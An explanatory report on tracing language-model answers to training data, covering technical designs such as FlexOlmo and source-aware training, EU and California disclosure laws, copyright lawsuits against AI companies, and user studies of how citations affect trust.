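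This still doesn't establish that the cited document caused the answer. The generated questions restate each document's facts, so the model may have learned a fact from them rather than from the document. To test this by removal, researchers would have to delete the document and all the text generated from it, then retrain the model. Neither team reports such a test. Huang and colleagues argue that a recalled title is evidence of where the model learned a fact, because the model learned the two together. That is plausible for new facts, but the model often pairs a fact with the wrong title. For example, it gave a good answer about why online communities decline as they grow, but cited a document on the far right in Canada for three of its claims.

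Other mistakes would be harder for a reader to notice. When asked how Boston was helping people without internet access, the model described subsidised smartphones and free workshops and cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure". The title sounds relevant, but the document doesn't support the claim. Huang and colleagues warn that such citations could mislead users who don't open them. Khalifa and colleagues measured citations only for correct answers, so their results can't show whether wrong answers come with equally convincing sources.

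A recalled title may work better as a starting point for a search than as a citation. In one test on the invented documents, the right title ranked first for 54.2 percent of the model's answers and in the top ten for 88.4 percent. A provider could fetch those ten documents and display only one that supports the answer. But a provider with access to the documents could use an ordinary search engine instead. On the same kind of questions, answers based on documents from a good search were right 62.2 percent of the time, compared with 31.9 percent for answers from memory. With a much weaker search, accuracy fell to 19.8 percent, so memory was mainly useful as a backup when search was poor.

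### Switching off part of a model

Another approach keeps data from different owners in separate parts of the model. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a model this way at the Allen Institute for AI. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a design in which some layers contain several alternative modules, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. If *x* is the token's internal representation, the layer's output is

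$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} w_i(x)\, M_i(x)$$

where *M*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *w*ᵢ(*x*) is the weight the router gives it. The router scores each expert by comparing *x* with a vector that represents that expert, and uses only the *k* experts with the highest scores.

FlexOlmo's experts are trained separately, each on its own dataset, whereas an ordinary mixture of experts trains them all together on all the data. The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public web text. They then played the part of seven data owners, each starting with a copy of that model. For each owner, they trained a new expert and its router vector on 50 billion tokens from the owner's dataset and left the rest of the model unchanged. The datasets were news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Finally,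 the researchers combined the experts into one model with 37 billion parameters, of which it uses 20 billion at a time.

To remove a dataset, an operator deletes its expert and router vector. Nothing else in the model depends on that dataset, so the result is the model the researchers would have built without it. Operators can therefore measure the leave-one-out effect of a whole dataset without retraining, much as with Dai and Gifford's ensembles of image generators. This holds exactly only if the developers skip an optional last step that adjusts all the router vectors together, because after that step the remaining vectors might still reflect the deleted dataset. Skipping it lowered the average benchmark score only slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3.

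Separate training reduced quality only modestly. The public model alone averaged 42.4 on the same benchmarks. In a smaller comparison with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts with access to all the data scored 46.3 with the same amount of training computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

Shi and colleagues tested removal by deleting the news expert. The model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. This shows that an operator can switch off a dataset, but not yet that switching one off can explain individual answers to users. To test that, an operator could run the same question with and without the news expert. If the model answers 1962 with it and 1964 without it, the news dataset changed the answer.

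Displaying the router's weights, for example as "40 percent news", would be easier but could mislead users. The router can send a token to the news expert because the text reads like news, even if the public expert would have given the same date. It also uses different combinations of experts at different layers. Removal avoids this problem, but it treats the whole dataset as one source. At the average length of OLMo 2's training documents, 50 billion tokens come to about 35 million documents. Removal also can't isolate a newspaper's influence if the public data contains copies of its articles.

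### OpenMined's attribution-based control

OpenMined wants data owners to decide how AI systems use their data, and users to decide which sources an answer draws on. It calls this broader goal attribution-based control. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* traces the current lack of control to two operations, copying data and adding it together. In ordinary training, the developer copies every document into one collection, and each training step adds the effects of many documents to the same parameters.

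OpenMined's main technical goal is to combine recent ideas from deep learning, cryptography and distributed systems into a practical way to reduce both operations. Trask and Strahm, in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, present attribution-based control as a possible framework, and acknowledge that large technical, legal and economic barriers keep most of the world's data out of reach. They mainly want to persuade owners to make more data available to AI, so better source displays would be a side benefit. FlexOlmo demonstrates one part of the idea. It lets owners contribute to a model without handing over their data, and lets them withdraw later.

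OpenMined's *for Publishers* invites publishers to beta test a service that would have AI systems query their content live instead of training on it. This form of retrieval would make it easy to record which publisher supplied a passage and to cut off access. But the model could still answer from its parameters rather than the passage, as Wallat and colleagues warned about ordinary citations.

### What Steerling-8B shows about its training data

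Guide Labs makes the boldest claim of this kind for a model that people can use. In February, its *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model that can trace any token it generates to its input, to concepts that people can understand and to its training data. In June, Plant and Guo's *Introducing Clarity* (2026) launched an invitation-only product based on the model and again promised that users could trace its output to training data.

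In *Alignment Without Retraining*, Guide Labs promises to identify "the specific training documents that shaped" a passage, but the method it describes supports a weaker claim. The system searches 11 billion pieces of text and traces the passage "semantically to the closest training documents". With 1.35 trillion training tokens, each piece averages about 120 tokens, so the results could be precise enough for a reader to check quickly. But a document can be close in meaning without having shaped the answer, as Dai and Gifford found with similar-looking images.

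Guide Labs gives examples in which the closest documents seem to explain troubling outputs, but leaves the details of the attribution method and a full evaluation to later work. Examples chosen for their striking matches can't show how often the closest document is a real cause. Until Guide Labs publishes a removal test, users should treat the documents as related reading. Even if Steerling-8B reliably shows which concepts produced an answer, this doesn't identify the documents it learned those concepts from.

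### Choosing between the designs

The designs differ in how small a source they can name and in how well researchers have tested them:

| Design | Smallest source | Evidence so far | Can developers add it to an existing model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-aware training | One document | 47% of citations right for correct answers, on invented biographies | Yes, for documents used in further training |
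| Cite Pretrain | One document | 24% to 33% of citations right for the 7-billion-parameter model | Yes, for documents used in further training |
| FlexOlmo | One owner's dataset | Removing news lowered performance on news writing but hardly on unrelated tasks | Yes, for new datasets |
| OpenMined's live queries | One publisher's content | A beta test | Yes, because the model does not train on the content |
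| Steerling-8B | A passage of about 120 tokens | Examples, with a full evaluation to follow | Guide Labs trained its own model |

Small sources are the most useful to readers, because a person can check one document but not 35 million. Yet only FlexOlmo can measure the effect of removing training data exactly, and only for whole datasets. Its design also requires more computation for each answer, two and a half times as much as the standard model in a version built on OLMo 2. That version scored 52.8 on average, compared with 49.8 for the standard model after the same amount of training computation.

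Adding these features to an existing model would leave most of its knowledge untraceable. Shi and colleagues built the OLMo 2 version from a model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They could switch off the mathematics and code experts they added, but not anything the model had learned from those 4 trillion tokens. Source-aware training provides identifiers only for the documents used in the added training.

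These designs would therefore suit new data better than old. A company that licensed a newspaper's archive could train a separate expert on it and run questions with the expert on and off. If the model still gave 1962 for the Space Needle with the expert off, the company could not honestly claim that the date depended on the newspaper. The company could still search the archive for an article that confirms the date.

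## Legal and commercial pressure to disclose sources

A law could require an AI company to publish a summary of its training data, to tell a copyright owner whether it used a particular work, or to show users which sources shaped an answer. The European Union and California now require such summaries, and lawsuits have forced OpenAI to give records to the publishers suing it. But neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law requires a company to show users which sources shaped an individual answer, and the main copyright lawsuits have not created that duty either.

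### Public summaries of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. Providers name the large public datasets they used and state whether they used licensed data, user data or synthetic data generated by other models. For web pages they collected themselves, they list the domains that supplied the most text, up to the top 10 percent of those scraped. Small companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

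Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post documentation of their training data on their websites. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* gives the current text, which lists 12 topics. The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and military systems available only to the federal government.

| | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
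|---|---|---|
| Sources | Large public datasets and the top scraped domains | Sources or owners of the datasets, in a high-level summary |
| Amount | A broad range for each type of data | Number of data points, as a range or estimate |
| Copyright | Steps taken to respect owners who opted out | Whether the data includes protected works, and whether the developer bought or licensed it |
| Dates | Period of web crawling and latest date of the data | Period of collection and date of first use |
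| Individual documents | Not required | Not required |
| Sources of an answer | Not required | Not required |

These categories are coarse. For text, the EU template offers three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens would fall in the middle range, and so would a corpus a thousand times smaller. If the list of domains included a large travel site, a reader would learn that the model had trained on some of its pages, but not whether the page about the Space Needle was one of them. A blog on its own small domain would probably not be listed.

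The summaries published in California can be even vaguer. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary covers all its systems together and sorts the data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, also names only broad groups, so an illustrator could not look up a particular drawing in either summary.

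Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so California would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

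### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and that the disclosures would give away trade secrets. In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case proceeds. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". But he also saw "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports. That was not enough, because a company that wants a law blocked at this stage has to show that it is likely to win.

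xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California's attorney general told the court that the law requires facts that help consumers choose between products, which he called "classic commercial speech" in a brief quoted by MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). US courts give such speech less protection than political speech. The judges heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI. The law remains in effect in the meantime.

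xAI wants the court to narrow the Zauderer doctrine, which lets governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. The Institute for Law & AI warns that this would call many other AI transparency rules into question. A law requiring sources beside every answer would probably face the same objection. A company could also argue more convincingly that such a law exposed its trade secrets, since the sources for thousands of answers would reveal far more about its data than a summary does.

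### Telling rights holders whether their work was used

The TRAIN Act, which US senators introduced in July 2025, would let individual copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records if they believed in good faith that it had trained on their work. If the developer refused, courts would presume that it had copied the work. The bill lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Under the bill, an author could learn that a book was in the training data, but not which answers it had influenced.

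For now, US rights holders mostly have to sue to get information about an AI system's sources. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and several other news organisations have joined the proceedings. In January 2026, a judge ruled that OpenAI must give the plaintiffs 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, as Law360 reported. In March, another order added 88 million logs from before OpenAI installed a filter that blocks the reproduction of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The plaintiffs' experts, but not the public, can search these records.

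### What plaintiffs have had to prove about outputs

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the copying of their books. They did not claim that Claude had given users infringing text, so they did not have to prove anything about its outputs. In June 2025, the judge ruled that training on the books was fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, but that building a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, the largest publicly reported sum for a copyright claim in the AI industry, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. The settlement pays about $3,000 per book. To qualify, a book had to be on a list of the pirated works, but it did not need to have influenced an answer. Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed the ruling on training.

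Outputs were the central evidence when the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that both storing them in the parameters and reproducing them for users infringed copyright. The court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were so long and distinctive, so GEMA did not need an influence function. A long OLMoTrace match is good evidence of origin for the same reason. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) notes that the court rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible because their prompts had caused the outputs. The first-instance judgment was open to appeal.

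The New York Times case concerns both training and outputs. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let key claims proceed, partly because the publishers had shown many allegedly infringing outputs, which made it plausible that ChatGPT's users were infringing copyright too, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025).

The two sides now disagree about how much such examples matter. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the company's expert found only 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' articles in the 20 million conversations, or 0.00012 percent. The publishers' own experts found similarly low rates. That figure offers limited reassurance because most people who use ChatGPT aren't asking about news. A more relevant test used prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles,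 and none of the more than 68,000 outputs reproduced an article. The publishers' experts tried much harder to extract text, using over 250 million prompts and special versions of the models. By OpenAI's account, they extracted passages from fewer than 2.6 percent of the works and, on average, less than 4.4 percent of the text of each of those works.

ChatGPT rarely reproduces articles word for word, but it can still use them. Copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts, and Judge Stein has ruled that a summary does not infringe if it shares only facts with the original. A source display could therefore correctly name a Times article as the cause of an answer that does not infringe copyright.

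All the parties asked for judgment without a trial in September 2026. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the US Justice Department supports OpenAI's fair use defence. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) notes that on November 2 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling. The final written replies were due on November 6, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases.

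At an October hearing in music publishers' case against Anthropic over song lyrics, another judge complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

### Does an untraceable output weaken a copyright claim?

Dai and Gifford found that generated images depend less on any single source as the training set grows, which could help AI companies defend themselves in court. A copyright owner who claims that an output copies their work has to connect the two, which is harder if the output would have been almost the same without the work. Dai told Semafor, "We might have to rethink what intellectual property means" (*Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds*, 2026).

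One problem with this defence is that many sources can contain the same protected text. If a model recites lyrics that appear on 1,000 websites, it would make more sense in a copyright claim to test the effect of removing every copy than of removing any one page. The defence is stronger when an output merely resembles a style that many artists share, and copyright does not protect style anyway.

Another reply is that a company copies a work when it collects it and trains on it, whatever the model later produces. The publishers in the Times case allege copying at five stages. PPC Land lists four: acquisition, training, grounding (giving retrieved pages to the model) and outputs. The fifth is redacted in the court papers. Even if OpenAI proved that no answer depends on a particular article, it could still have downloaded that article.

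To prove copying for training, the publishers compare their articles with the text in the defendants' datasets. The Times and the Daily News group seek immediate judgment only for articles where at least 80 percent of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a sequence of 16 words. A jury would consider the remaining articles. The publishers claim rights in more than 10.8 million works, but according to OpenAI, the publishers' experts contend that OpenAI used only 6.3 million in training.

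A US appeals court has ruled against a company that trained a legal search tool on summaries copied from the Westlaw database, even though the tool showed users court opinions, not the summaries. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect the ruling's reasoning to be tested in such cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

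Copying for training can still be lawful, as the judge in the Anthropic case held. Outputs matter again here because courts deciding on fair use consider whether the copying harms the market for the original. The publishers argue that AI can flood the market with cheap articles that compete with theirs. They calculate that a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices. This argument, which lawyers call market dilution, doesn't require anyone to trace an output to a particular source. Attribution decay would therefore weaken claims about individual outputs much more than claims about training.

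### Credit under open licences

Open licences let anyone reuse a work on certain conditions, which often include credit. Most Creative Commons licences require people who share a work, or an adaptation of it, to name the original creator. The MIT licence for software requires people to keep the copyright notice with any copy or substantial portion of the code.

These conditions apply only to uses that need the copyright owner's permission. A chatbot that learned from Wikipedia when the Space Needle was built can state the date without crediting anyone, because copyright does not cover facts. If it reproduces several paragraphs of the article, it probably has to give credit, unless an exception such as fair use applies. The courts have not yet settled whether training itself needs permission.

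In its July 2026 article, Creative Commons argues for attribution as good practice and sets the legal question aside. Credit gives readers evidence for a claim, shows respect for other people's work and brings traffic and money to its creators. The organisation recommends giving the title, author, source and licence. Most AI systems provide less, even when they cite a retrieved page, because a bare link names neither the author nor the licence. The author's name could help a reader judge whether to believe the answer, while the licence mainly helps someone who wants to reuse the text. The licence would also be difficult to provide because datasets often have missing or incorrect licence labels.

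Programmers have so far failed to defend their rights in openly available code in court. In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit alleging that OpenAI and Microsoft took code from public GitHub repositories. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not made it clear enough that they were challenging the use of their code as an input to AI.

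US law also forbids deliberately removing copyright notices and similar information to hide infringement. The publishers in the Times case accuse OpenAI of this. OpenAI replies that its software extracts readable text from messy web pages and loses notices as a side effect. It also cites an expert who reviewed 68 alleged verbatim reproductions and concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. The source can be obvious even if ChatGPT doesn't display it, because someone who asks for the opening of a named Times article already knows where the text comes from, unlike someone who asks a general question. Even if the publishers win on this point, the law wouldn't oblige OpenAI to show the sources of every answer, because it covers notices on copied works.

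### What creators, users and developers want

Wührl and colleagues argue that no single form of attribution can satisfy everyone. A novelist may let a company train on their books in return for payment, while an academic may let a chatbot use a paper for free but insist on a citation. Users may want to check a claim, avoid accidental plagiarism or simply get a quick answer. AI companies want revenue and a good reputation. These aims conflict even when a user is only checking a fact. A journalist may want their article quoted so that the chatbot can't misrepresent it, while the user would rather read a short summary.

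The researchers propose that the affected groups negotiate the purpose of attribution first, and only then choose a method. They distinguish three criteria for crediting a work:

| Criterion | What it can establish | Who it could suit |
|---|---|---|
| The output resembles the work | A reader can compare the two | A programmer looking for the origin of an algorithm |
| The work influenced the output | The model would have behaved differently without it | A creator who wants payment in proportion to influence |
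| The developer used the work at all | The work was part of training or retrieval | A dataset owner who only wants public acknowledgement |

The first two correspond to corroborative and contributive attribution. The last requires the least computation, because a developer needs only an honest list of its data, but the list can't be used to explain an answer.

Users may have the least say in such negotiations. Wührl and colleagues point out that users are the largest and least organised group, whereas publishers and AI companies have lawyers. A deal between the two could produce a display designed to count payments. To pay people fairly, a provider needs to account for every contributor, even if 900 websites repeat a fact, but a reader checking whether the fact is true is better off with one or two reliable pages.

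### Paying creators for their influence

Some companies already link attribution to payment. ProRata runs an "answer engine" that retrieves articles from partner publishers and promises to share 50 percent of its revenue with them. It has a deal with a Danish organisation that, according to Wührl and colleagues, represents 99 percent of the country's news industry organisations. The deal's financial terms are not public.

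ProRata aims to divide the publishers' half in proportion to how much each one contributed to the answers. Suppose a month's answers earn $1,000, so the publishers share $500. If the attribution method gives newspaper A 60 percent of the credit and newspaper B 40 percent, A receives $300 and B $200. An error of ten percentage points in the scores would move $50 from one to the other. Such errors are easier to find with retrieved articles than with training data, because testing the effect of removing an article doesn't require retraining the model.

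Wührl and colleagues also imagine a writing assistant that pays fiction writers. If it suggested a plot similar to a distinctive published one, it would name the author and pay them a tiny amount, then a larger amount if the user adopted the idea. The researchers call this a moonshot because it requires software that can recognise similar stories, not just similar wording.

Music companies have a strong reason to want payment for the influence of training data, since a generated song might draw on thousands of recordings. *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, a paper from Sony's AI research group (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026), suggests that attribution could help distribute royalties, but says that current methods are too unreliable for widespread use.

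Their own method makes a copy of the model and trains it to forget one generated item while continuing to train it on the original data. They then check which training items the copy has become worse at reconstructing. The score for each training item is an average of

$$\frac{L_2 - L_1}{|L_2| + |L_1| + \epsilon}$$

where *L*₁ is the original model's loss on the item, *L*₂ is the altered copy's loss and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A rise in loss from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a score of about 0.33, while an equal rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives only 0.09. The formula therefore measures the change relative to how well the model handled the item before.

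The method clearly outperformed earlier ones on three collections of images, but the researchers did not test it on music. They also acknowledge that forgetting an output does not prove that a training item caused it, although earlier experiments found that the two kinds of influence are correlated. When they retrained a model with a random 40 percent of its data removed, it generated images strikingly similar to the original model's. This suggests that most individual items would earn almost nothing if royalties followed a strict leave-one-out rule. The industry would need another way to divide the money, and the scores can't determine which way is fair.

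Payment also gives people a reason to manipulate the scores. Suppose two websites state the same fact and share $100 equally. If the owner of one publishes two more copies under other names, an equal split among the four pages gives that owner $75. Wührl and colleagues recommend crediting the oldest matching source to discourage this. Their rule can fail if a copyist puts a false date on a page or if the original is missing from the company's data. The researchers also warn that a developer could avoid paying by having another model rewrite the data first, unless the original authors keep their claim to the rewritten text.

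AI companies could bias the results as well. A company that pays sources for their influence would save money by choosing an attribution method that yields low estimates, and published methods disagree enough to give it a choice. A more basic problem is that paying for influence rewards a false page as much as a true one if both shaped an answer. For training data, a flat licence fee would avoid many of these problems, since the parties can agree on a price for a whole archive without tracing any answers. But a flat fee would give the company no reason to build a source display.

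### When an attribution log becomes evidence

To pay sources according to their influence on answers, a company has to record which sources contributed to which answers, and that record could help a copyright owner sue it. In the Times case, ordinary chat logs have already become important evidence. For months, OpenAI had to keep logs that it would normally have deleted, until the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended that general duty. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Times and 16 other media organisations asked the court in July 2026 to punish OpenAI for allegedly withholding evidence.

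The publishers' experts had to search millions of conversations for copied text. A log of training sources would save them much of that work and would also help them find answers that used an article without repeating its words. Such a log could be unfair to the company, because today's influence scores sometimes rank irrelevant documents first, and a plaintiff could present one of those errors as an admission. It could also help the defence by showing that a newspaper's archive rarely influenced answers. But a company can't know in advance whether the log would help or hurt its case, and it can avoid the risk by never creating one.

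The risk is smaller for retrieved pages, whose links users can already see, and for licensed archives, whose owners have agreed to their use. Companies therefore have good reason to show these sources but not unlicensed training data. A user could then see a licensed newspaper cited for the date of the Space Needle, even though the model learned the date from a blog whose owner never gave permission.

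## What users do when sources are visible

Visible sources can help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones, but the benefit depends on what the sources contain and how easy they are to read. In the experiment that best measures this, links to accurate pages led people to accept right answers more often and wrong answers less often, although most participants never opened a link. Other experiments found that citations raise people's stated trust in AI answers, but higher trust doesn't show that people judge the answers better. Nearly all of this research used web pages or other retrieved evidence, so researchers know much less about how people would use training documents.

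### Accurate links and the reliance gap

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Every question came with a prepared response from "Theta", a fictional AI assistant, and half of Theta's answers were wrong. Responses included three links, an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details), both or neither. Each participant saw every combination of correctness, links and explanation once, and did not find out which answers were right.

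ChatGPT wrote the responses and Perplexity supplied the links. The researchers found that all the linked pages were real and relevant, and that most of the information seemed accurate. This accuracy matters for the result because a page with the right population figures contradicts the wrong answer about Brazil.

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns show how many of 100 final answers would be right if the AI were right 50 or 90 percent of the time. The 90 percent column is a projection that assumes people would treat a better AI the same way.

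| Response included | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reliance gap | Good decisions, AI right 50% of the time | Good decisions, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5 | 62.7 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points | 52.6 | 69.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7 | 72.1 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points | 51.5 | 74.2 |

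Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen hard questions. They had tested 32 questions on 50 other people and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

Adding sources to a bare answer moved the gap by 16.2 points, from −11.0 to +5.2. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. When the response already had an explanation, adding sources moved the gap by 7.6 points, with a margin of error of about 9, so the true effect could be zero.

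Even with sources, participants accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. The explanations counteracted the sources by making every answer more convincing. On these figures, adding an explanation to the sources would still produce more good decisions if the AI were right more than about 57 percent of the time. However, if the AI were right 90 percent of the time, someone who accepted every answer would make 90 good decisions out of 100, more than with any of these displays.

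### How often people open sources

When Theta provided links, participants opened at least one 26 percent of the time. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one in all four responses that had them. The rate ranged from 22 to 28 percent across versions of the response, and it was no higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

Those who did open links made better decisions:

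| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reliance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links shown | 72.7% | 80.5% | −7.8 points |
| Links shown but not opened | 74.8% | 75.8% | −1.0 point |
| At least one link opened | 81.7% | 63.0% | +18.7 points |

Participants chose whether to open a link, so these groups are not a fair comparison. More careful people may have opened more links and thought harder about the answers. Participants spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a link and about one minute when they didn't. Still, the pattern fits what participants wrote afterwards. Forty-five said they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it.

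People who opened a link still accepted 63 percent of the wrong answers. They may have opened only one of the three pages, or missed the relevant figure on it.

Studies of real products also find that people seldom open sources. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge answers from nine chatbots. The students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 percent of the time for every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots with less accurate references. The sample is too small for the differences between chatbots to be reliable.

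People probably click even less when nobody has asked them to judge an answer. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 (*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, 2025). They clicked a link in Google's AI summary in 1 percent of their visits to pages with a summary. Many of those searches were presumably unimportant, and a reader may learn something from a site's name without clicking.

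By contrast, people often check sources when someone is watching. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people explained their reasoning on a video call while using ChatGPT, and they opened sources 64 percent of the time. A lab test that encourages careful reading can therefore overestimate how much showing sources would help in ordinary use.

Whether people check an answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Their existing trust in chatbots was a better predictor of checking than the properties of the answers.

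Participants who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. Yazan and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people who searched for information about false news articles became more likely to believe the articles. A search can lead to pages that repeat the same false claims.

### What citations do to stated trust

When people rarely open sources, the presence of a citation may influence them more than its content. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, while others saw random ones taken from earlier participants' questions.

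Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant, so a company would gain little stated trust by adding more links after the first.

Ding and colleagues' analysis doesn't establish their conclusion that even random citations increased trust. They estimate that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random ones scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones. Random citations therefore scored about 0.13 points higher than no citations, a difference the researchers did not test. The spread of the ratings implies a standard error of roughly 0.11, so the true difference could easily be zero.

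The gap in trust between answers with relevant and random citations is also puzzling, because participants had little chance to tell the two apart. Each citation appeared as a number and showed its web address only when someone hovered over it. Participants did this for 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or just under 10 percent. For the answers they checked to account for the whole gap, trust ratings for those answers would need to fall by almost three points on average. Yet answers with random citations that people checked still had an average rating of 7.55. Part of the gap may be due to chance, especially because the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent.

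People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. This may be because people who were already doubtful checked more often. Even discovering a random citation did not noticeably lower people's trust in later answers.

Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) provides better evidence on bad citations. In a randomised experiment with a large sample representative of the US population, they found that links and citations increased trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented. This increase in trust is unwarranted if it is the same for real and invented links.

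### Source icons in a larger experiment

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot conversation about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and the screenshot had source icons, a confidence rating, both or neither. Participants rated the screenshot, then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again.

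Before the reveal, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and of wrong ones at 3.63. One wrong answer advised watering a snake plant every day. Another gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times the correct dose.

Source icons and confidence ratings made little difference. Average perceived accuracy ranged from 3.66 for a speech bubble with a confidence rating to 3.79 for source icons. No two displays differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Stated trust was slightly higher with source icons than with a confidence percentage.

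The topic had a clearer effect:

| | Gardening | Physics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Enough information to judge the answer, out of 5 | 3.37 | 3.54 | 3.31 |
| Change in trust after the reveal | −0.56 | −0.46 | −0.44 |

The top and bottom rows include only people who saw a confidence rating or a statement of confidence. On average, trust fell after the reveal because wrong answers lowered it by 1.42 points, while right answers raised it by only 0.45. This fall showed no statistically significant differences between topics.

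Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer affected their trust. Warren and colleagues see this as a sign that accuracy matters most. But sources are useful mainly to people who don't yet know whether the answer is right, so this result isn't evidence against showing them. The small effects before the reveal are a bigger concern, but they also have a simple explanation, which is that participants saw a picture of source icons and couldn't open the sources. The experiment tested whether an answer is more believable when it appears to have sources, not whether reading the sources helps.

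### Showing the evidence beside the answer

People read much more when the evidence is already on the page. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants could click boxes next to each verdict to open two short evidence documents. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

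Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4 percent of the time when it was right and 35.7 percent when it was wrong, a reliance gap of 37.7 points.

The evidence can't explain the whole gap, because every participant had access to it. The task also made caution easy, because participants could choose to do more research without deciding that the AI was wrong. People in the Theta experiment had to pick one of two answers. The instructions told participants that the evidence was reasonably reliable, which nobody can promise about the open web.

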